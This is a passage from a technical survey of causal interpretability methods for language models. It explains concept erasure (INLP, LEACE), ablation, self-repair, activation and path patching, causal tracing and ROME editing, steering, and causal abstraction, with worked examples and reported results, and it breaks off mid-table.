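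The kind of damage also matches the information removed. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In their examples, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". A model without information about word classes should make this sort of mistake, so the result meets Harding's use criterion.

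Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, because when the word to be predicted was hidden, deleting it did the most harm in layers 5 to 7.

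Elazar and colleagues concluded more broadly that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict the damage from removing a property. Across the six properties, the rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. I would not put much weight on this correlation.

Six properties is a small sample, and some of their labels are easier to guess than others. Always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities but 11% for dependency labels. If the probes are ranked by how far they beat that guess, the same figures show a correlation of about 0.77 with the damage from removing each property. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it.

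### The smallest edit that defeats a linear probe

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaced the repeated training with a formula. The method relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear probe's average output on Texas prompts equals its output at the average Texas state. Cross-entropy is convex in the probe's output, so the average loss on Texas prompts is at least the loss at the average Texas state. If Texas and California prompts have the same average state, the probe can do no better than if it received that one vector for every prompt, in which case it could only make a constant guess.

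Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, in mean squared distance. For a property with two values it comes to

h* = h − s · [a·(h − μ)] / (a·s), with a = Σ⁻¹s

Here μ is the average hidden state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and s is the average hidden state for Texas minus the average for California. The best least-squares probe predicts the U.S. state from the component of h along a, while changing the U.S. state moves h along s. INLP removes the component of h along the probe's direction, whereas LEACE subtracts just enough of s to bring the probe's output to its average.

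In the two-dimensional example, s = (0, 2) and a = (−2, 2), so the formula turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁). Both questions become (1, 1) and both statements become (−1, −1), which removes the state but preserves the phrasing. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated half of the amnesic probing experiments with the newer method. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was again 94.1 before any directions were deleted. Each random control deletes as many directions as the method beside it.

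| Property | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE did more damage than its control for all three, but the losses were much smaller. Deleting the coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 4 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues had measured with INLP. BERT does seem to use all three properties, but most of the original damage probably came from other information that INLP deleted.

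Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages, gave similar results. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection blocks linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. INLP remains common, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it and mention neither alternative.

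Later layers can also rebuild a property that was erased at only one layer. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the layers above scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to states that the earlier edits have already changed. Erasing part of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. That is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting with word frequencies alone, which suggests that the edits damaged more than the model's handling of grammar.

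Nonlinear information can survive any of these edits. Suppose the Texas prompts lie at +2 or −2 along some direction, equally often, and the California prompts at +1 or −1. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But a feedforward block can use two neurons to compute the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which separates Texas from California perfectly. Even a linear probe can get 75% of the prompts right by labeling only values above 1.5 as "Texas". The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that measure ranking. It also discusses newer methods that aim to make the hidden state statistically independent of the property. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how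 the data arose.

### Ablating heads, neurons and connections

While erasure targets a property wherever it appears in a hidden state, ablation removes everything that one part of the model contributes, whatever it encodes. An experimenter can ablate an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer by replacing its output during a run. To ablate a connection, the experimenter replaces the output only in the input to one later component, or blocks one attention link, as Sharma and colleagues did in their bracket models.

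The result depends on the replacement value. For example, a head might write 7 units along some direction on the Dallas prompt, 3 on a prompt about Los Angeles, and 5 on average across all prompts.

Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0 to test whether the model can work without the head. The other components were trained alongside a head that usually writes about 5, so they may fail without that constant even though it carries no information about Dallas. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason. A cut-down model had to keep more components to work with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

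Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, here 5, to test whether the answer depends on what is special about this prompt. But that average can be a vector that no actual prompt produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output on another, randomly drawn prompt, such as the 3 from Los Angeles. That output may support a wrong answer, however, so the measured damage combines the effects of removing the right information and adding wrong information. The result also varies with the prompt drawn, so experimenters have to average over several draws.

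*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another replacement, a constant trained to keep the model's error as low as possible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts this constant at the mean and improves it by gradient descent. Because the constant is chosen to disrupt the model as little as possible, the remaining damage shows how much the model loses without the head's information about the prompt. When researchers take the replacement from another prompt instead, they can choose one that differs from the original in a single respect, which turns the ablation into a swap.

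### Damage from collateral loss

A drop in performance supports a claim about Texas only if the edit removed the information about Texas and nothing else. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* that this is often impossible to be sure of when editing hidden states, and they prefer to edit the sentence itself.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how far edits fall short of their intended effect. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", with a blank for the verb. The edit should change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and leave that of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. They checked this with separate validation probes for both properties, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were statistically independent.

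Completeness measures whether the edit did its job. If an edit should remove a property with k values, the validation probe ought to end up giving each value a probability of 1/k, and

completeness = 1 − k/(k−1) · δ(probe's prediction after the edit, uniform distribution)

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the edit should write in a new value instead, the target is a probability of one for that value, and the factor k/(k−1) disappears. Selectivity measures whether the other property stayed put:

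selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction after the edit, prediction before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible. Suppose that after an attempt to remove the subject's number, the probe still says singular with a probability of 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the prediction for the other noun moves from 0.9 to 0.7, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.78. Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability, and which here comes to 0.53. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and a reliability of zero.

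At BERT's last layer, INLP reached a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same probes to push the hidden state to the opposite value, reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. Methods that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe also replaced the value fairly completely, but they disturbed the other noun much more, with selectivities of about 0.4. These methods were still the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but no method did well everywhere.

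The low scores for removal may be partly an artefact of the validation probe. It is trained on ordinary sentences, where the subject always has a number, and nobody knows how it should behave on a hidden state without one. But the model has the same problem, since its later layers have never processed such a state either. Canby and colleagues tested one model on one grammatical rule and did not include LEACE, so their results apply more to INLP and its relatives than to erasure in general.

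Sometimes no linear edit can remove one feature without damaging another. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them, so every feature's contribution is known. In some of these networks, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the detection of B to chance, but raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. If the cosine between two directions is ρ, a linear map that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 2.3 when the cosine is −0.9, and when the cosine is −1, as with A and B, no such map exists. If the superposition hypothesis is right, milder versions of this conflict should be common in language models.

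Samanta and colleagues also trained the networks to stop reporting B while keeping the hidden state fixed. The B output's ability to distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it fell from 0.85 to 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring only that output's bias, a single number, raised the score to 0.82. When training could also change the hidden state, restoring the bias no longer helped and a linear probe found almost no trace of B, but more flexible probes still detected some. These are toy networks, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the results show that a feature can disappear from the output and still be easy to recover.

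### No damage because of a backup

The opposite error is to conclude from an unchanged answer that the model didn't use the removed part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output, read with the logit lens, adds to the score of the predicted word. The second was how much that score dropped after they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

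Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the contribution of the attention heads in layer 20 rose substantially. Some late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the predicted word's score, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

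Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the head's contribution. In measurements across a million tokens, self-repair occurred for many heads of Pythia-1B, especially in the later layers, and in other models of various sizes. It was rarely complete and varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

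Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from a part of the model that most analyses ignore, the rescaling step before the final scores. It divides the hidden state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the state counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing but the rescaling after it,

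change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. How often the ratio exceeds 1 also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

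So an experimenter who removes the representation of Texas and still gets "Austin" needs further tests. One is to hold the outputs of all later components at their original values, which stops them from compensating and shows what the removed part contributed directly. Another is to ablate the suspected backup at the same time, which shows whether the answer depended on having at least one of the two. Neither test accounts for a backup that nobody has thought of.

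## Swapping activations between inputs, from 2020

Removing information about Texas from a hidden state may produce a vector that no prompt would, which makes any damage to the model's output hard to interpret. Activation patching instead replaces part of the model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from a run on another prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the city they name, the swap mostly changes what the model encodes about the city.

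### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, break the method into a few steps. On the Dallas prompt, they would go as follows:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions correspond.
2. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and store one part of its internal state, for instance the hidden state at the city's position after layer 12.
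3. Run the model on the Dallas prompt, but overwrite the hidden state at that layer and position with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts matters.

A common measure for step 4 is the logit difference, which here is the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". If it is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −3 on the Oakland prompt and −1.6 in the changed run, the swap has moved it (4 + 1.6) / (4 + 3) = 80% of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer scores to probabilities because the same change in score can change a probability by very different amounts. With only two possible answers, raising the difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Austin" from 27%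 to 73%, but raising it from −5 to −3 raises the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%. The logit difference can mislead too. A swap that only damages the model lowers the score of whichever answer was ahead, which looks like movement towards the other answer, so it helps to check the two scores separately.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while swapping in states from an Italian translation shows where it processes the language. Neither swap finds components that work the same way on both prompts, such as any that make the model answer with a place.

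### Causal mediation

The method comes partly from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

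Vig and colleagues applied this to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of early transformer language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio y of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a neuron or attention head z, they split it into

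direct effect = y("man" prompt, z from the "nurse" run) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse" prompt, z from the "man" run) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. An experimenter can run the same model on the same sentence as often as necessary, whereas a medical researcher can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and swapped the attention weights of individual heads. In the smallest standard GPT-2, swapping ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as swapping all 144. Many of the other 134 had opposing effects that partly cancelled those of the rest. The researchers also measured the total effect in a copy of the model with random weights. On the sentences about professions, it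 averaged 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model, so the bias comes from training.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea to ask where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

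- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter stores all its hidden states.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the word vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one clean hidden state back.

If p is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

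total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, the one after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. States near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which was expected because the model is about to produce the answer there. The site at the subject's last token was a new discovery, and restoring the outputs of feedforward blocks there brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

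Meng and colleagues also tested whether the information has to pass through those feedforward blocks. They restored a clean hidden state as before, but kept the feedforward outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in a higher layer still did. They concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers take in the subject and produce facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token. On the Dallas prompt, this would mean the model produces "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" before any attention head copies it to the last token.

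Restoring one state shows that the information is available there, but the location is only approximate when experimenters restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers at once, as they often do. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer without any restoration, and they recommend using a second real prompt instead of noise.

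### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it, directly or indirectly. Path patching replaces the output only on chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the circuit, or set of components, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

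Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's contribution to the final scores with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Later heads still received the head's original output. Swapping any of three heads near the top of the network caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to.

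Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Where a head attends depends on a vector called a query, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They found four earlier heads that mattered. Replacing these heads' contributions made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four heads normally suppress attention to the repeated name.

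The researchers also found heads in earlier layers that detect the repeated name. These heads seem to pass on mainly where the name first occurred, rather than which name it was. Changing the position information in their output reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing the suppressing heads did, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

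The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over sentences with three different names, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. If the model picks the name that doesn't repeat, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause more errors. Adding such a sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%.

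But the circuit isn't complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, almost as large as the 3.56 they set out to explain. One reason is self-repair, in which backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. The circuit also doesn't explain what the feedforward blocks do. Wang and colleagues left them in place, and the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

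*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this kind of backward search. The method first tests the connections into the output, then the connections into whatever proved important.

### Restoring a state and damaging a state

Causal tracing puts a state from a clean run into a damaged run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, called noising, by putting states from another prompt into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it. The two methods often find different components.

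Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes A alone.

| How C works | Restore A in a damaged run | Damage A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | answer lost |
| C needs only one of A and B | answer restored | no effect |

In the first row, restoring A doesn't help because B is still damaged. This could happen when an attention head depends on one earlier component to determine where it attends and on another to supply the information it copies. In the second row, damaging A does no harm because B is enough. The direct route from Dallas to Austin and the route through Texas could form such a pair. An experimenter therefore needs to try both restoring and damaging states to detect A in both cases. Causal tracing only restores states, so it may miss those that matter only in combination.

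Denoising can also bypass earlier steps that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there detects the combination. If an experimenter replaces both words with random ones, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", although the head and both words are still corrupted. This happens because the restored output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Noising would show that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

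For the same reason, a "sufficient" state is sufficient only together with everything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both call for a country, so swapping activations between them can find the states that determine which country the model names, but not the states that make it name a country at all.

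### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model's weights at the site they had traced. They treat the second weight matrix W of a feedforward block as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the key that the block computes at the end of "Space Needle", search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and set

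W* = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W* by k gives exactly v, while the use of C keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. This method, ROME, made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases. Ordinary further training of one layer reached 99.6%, though, so the high success rate alone doesn't show that the location was right.

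Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict how well each fact can be edited at a given layer. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. If a model stores a fact in layer 6, an edit to layer 6 should work better for that fact than for one stored elsewhere. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

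This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the better cases was an artificial goal modeled on causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

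This result refutes the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. It also weakens the case for confirming a location by editing there, a common practice, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well. It does not refute the claim that the traced states carry the fact while the model answers, because tracing swaps hidden states during a run, while ROME changes weights. Information also builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues say that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

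Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods for aligning a language model to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. Localisation may still help in some cases. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares two ways of correcting failures of AI agents, weight updates confined to causally identified layers and unrestricted updates. In a Qwen model, the confined update did nearly as well with 3.3 million trainable parameters as the unrestricted one did with 15 million, but across five model families the paper found no general rule for when this works.

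### Steering

Steering also edits hidden states, but the new value need not come from any run. It adds a vector:

h* = h + αd

The direction d might be the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, or the decoder direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature. The number α sets how strongly d is added. Even if adding the direction for refusal makes the model refuse, the model may not normally use that direction to refuse.

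A strong push can have this effect for another reason. Suppose a feature takes values up to about 30 on ordinary prompts, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 40) from it, so the neuron always outputs zero on those prompts. If an experimenter pushes the feature to 118, the neuron outputs 78, and whatever it feeds will change. The behaviour then changes through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. Swaps that change only a few directions can have a similar problem, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows for the task with Mary and John.

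Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on a well-known result. In 2025, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that distinguish films, songs, cities and basketball players the model knows from ones it doesn't. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature made the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this on 400 questions about unknown entities, where steering raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%. The vector they added was about twice as long as the hidden state.

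They then set the feature to chosen values on 400 new questions, editing only the last token of the entity's name. Without any edit, the feature's value there never exceeded 31.7.

| Value of the feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
| 117.8, where the published steering takes it | 49.0% |

The natural value had almost no effect (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points). The extreme value had a clear effect, but a smaller one than the published steering, which also edits the tokens after the name.

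Edits of natural size can change this model's behaviour. Setting a separate direction, for refusing instructions, to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

The companion feature for known entities failed a similar test. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Common names also raise the known-entity feature's value. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full difference of 11.2. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

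### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure how much a feature matters at natural values, Che and Li pair an input c₁ that shows a behaviour with a matched input c₀ that shows less of it. Z₁ and Z₀ are the feature's values on the two inputs, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The average natural difference in behaviour is

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

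where E is the average over pairs. Installation copies the feature's value from c₁ into c₀, and removal does the reverse:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

A value of 1 means that the swap accounts for the whole natural difference. For downstream rescue, the experimenter first makes an edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restores the feature to Z₁ while leaving the earlier edit in place:

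rescue = E[Y(edited and restored) − Y(edited)] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(edited)]

Rescue is the share of the earlier edit's effect that restoring the feature reverses. Che and Li use installation to measure sufficiency, and the larger of removal and rescue to measure how much the model uses the feature.

Their most successful case is a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The behaviour is the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's, which averaged 4.10 after singular subjects and −3.21 after plural ones, a difference of 7.32 before rounding. Installing the features' singular values after plural subjects raised the average from −3.21 to 3.71, so installation is 6.93/7.32, or 0.95. Installing their plural values after singular subjects lowered it from 4.10 to −2.85, so removal is also 0.95. An edit to the word vectors lowered the average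 from 4.10 to 2.89, and restoring the features brought it back to 3.95, so rescue is 1.06/1.21, or 0.88.

The table compares these results with those for the entity features. It also includes two known–unknown directions computed from average hidden states, without an autoencoder. Che and Li, who computed these directions, didn't run the rescue test on the single features.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
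|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Same features, values matched more exactly | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

Individually, the two features account for little of the natural difference. The average natural gap in the unknown-entity feature is only 4.6 units, while the published steering shifts it by about 113. But the estimates come from 148 pairs and are imprecise. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for a third of the difference or none of it.

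The two directions show why judging a representation requires both kinds of swap. In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, which is expected if other components carry the same information. In Gemma, removal has more effect than installation, which would fit a direction that is necessary but works only together with something else. Che and Li add that self-repair may have hidden some of the effect in Llama, and that editing one token tests only one location of a computation that may be spread over several.

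The first two rows of the table use the same features but write them into the model in different ways. The first method adds the requested change along the autoencoder's decoder directions. The second adjusts the hidden state until the autoencoder's encoder outputs almost exactly the requested values. The second method matches the features more closely but the behaviour less closely, because the model's later layers take the hidden state as input, not the autoencoder's description of it.

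The agreement features show that high scores are possible, but comparing them with the entity features isn't entirely fair. The agreement set spans all six layers of a tiny model, and agreement is a much simpler task than deciding whether to answer a question. The set's size alone doesn't explain the result, however, because random sets with the same number of features and similar activity changed the verb scores by only 0.28 to 0.65.

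### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a component carries an instruction such as "add", moving its output to another prompt should make the model add there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

1. Necessity: does ablating the head damage one kind of task more than others?
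2. Decodability: can a probe read the task from the head's output?
3. Ablation reversal: after the ablation, does putting back the head's own output repair the damage on the same prompt?
4. Cross-prompt transfer: does the head's output from one prompt make the model perform that prompt's computation on another?

Qwen's results on clock-time tasks looked promising. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on the other task types. Task information could also be read from the heads. For the leading head, restoring normal output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the ablation's effect, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. This suggested that the head acts while the model processes the prompt.

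For the transfer test, one prompt might ask for the time three hours after 8:00, and the other for the time three hours before 8:00. If the head carries "add", copying its output from the first prompt into the second should favour 11:00 over 5:00. Quirke found that the log-probability of the answer from the addition prompt rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

Quirke also ran a same-computation control, in which the two prompts require the same operation and differ only in other respects. The increase there was 1.338, a factor of about 3.8. Other candidate answers rose as well, including ones that merely had the right format. The head's output therefore seems to carry general context from the prompt rather than the operation, although the earlier increase by itself would look like a transfer of addition. This may not be surprising, because the head is in the first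 layer, where it reads little more than word vectors.

Other heads failed more clearly. One head in Llama was necessary for questions about the properties of numbers, such as whether a number is odd or prime, and restoring its output repaired all the damage. But moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001. None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests.

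Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls on only roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and type of computation. Each type had 25 items built from fixed templates. The transfer tests concentrate on selected attention heads, so a portable instruction to add might still exist in the feedforward blocks or be spread over many components.

The transfer test might also have missed such an instruction. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The clock-time test resembles the second case, because any instruction carried by the head's output would have to override the one already in the prompt. Such an override worked in a small transformer that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction, in one of three training runs. In the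 other two, no compact state carried the operation strongly enough for the test to be informative.

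## Testing a whole causal model of the computation, from 2021

Activation patching can show that a location matters, but the answer may change for reasons the experimenter didn't have in mind. An experimenter who first writes down a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer can predict the exact output after every swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test based on such predictions. The test uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal system accurately summarizes a complicated one. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

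### Predicting the result of a swap

The test goes as follows:

1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those the algorithm computes from it.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network.
3. Run the network on one input, the base, but overwrite that part with its contents from a run on another input, the source. Make the same change to the variable in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

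Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c. One algorithm for this computes an intermediate variable s = a + b and then outputs s + c. The hypothesis is that a certain location L in the network holds s. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If s is taken from the source while the rest of the base input stays the same, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12 when it runs on the base input with L's contents replaced by those from the source run. Neither input sums to 12, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

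One pair of inputs isn't enough, though, because if L held b + c instead, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. A second source, (4, 5, 9), distinguishes the two hypotheses.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
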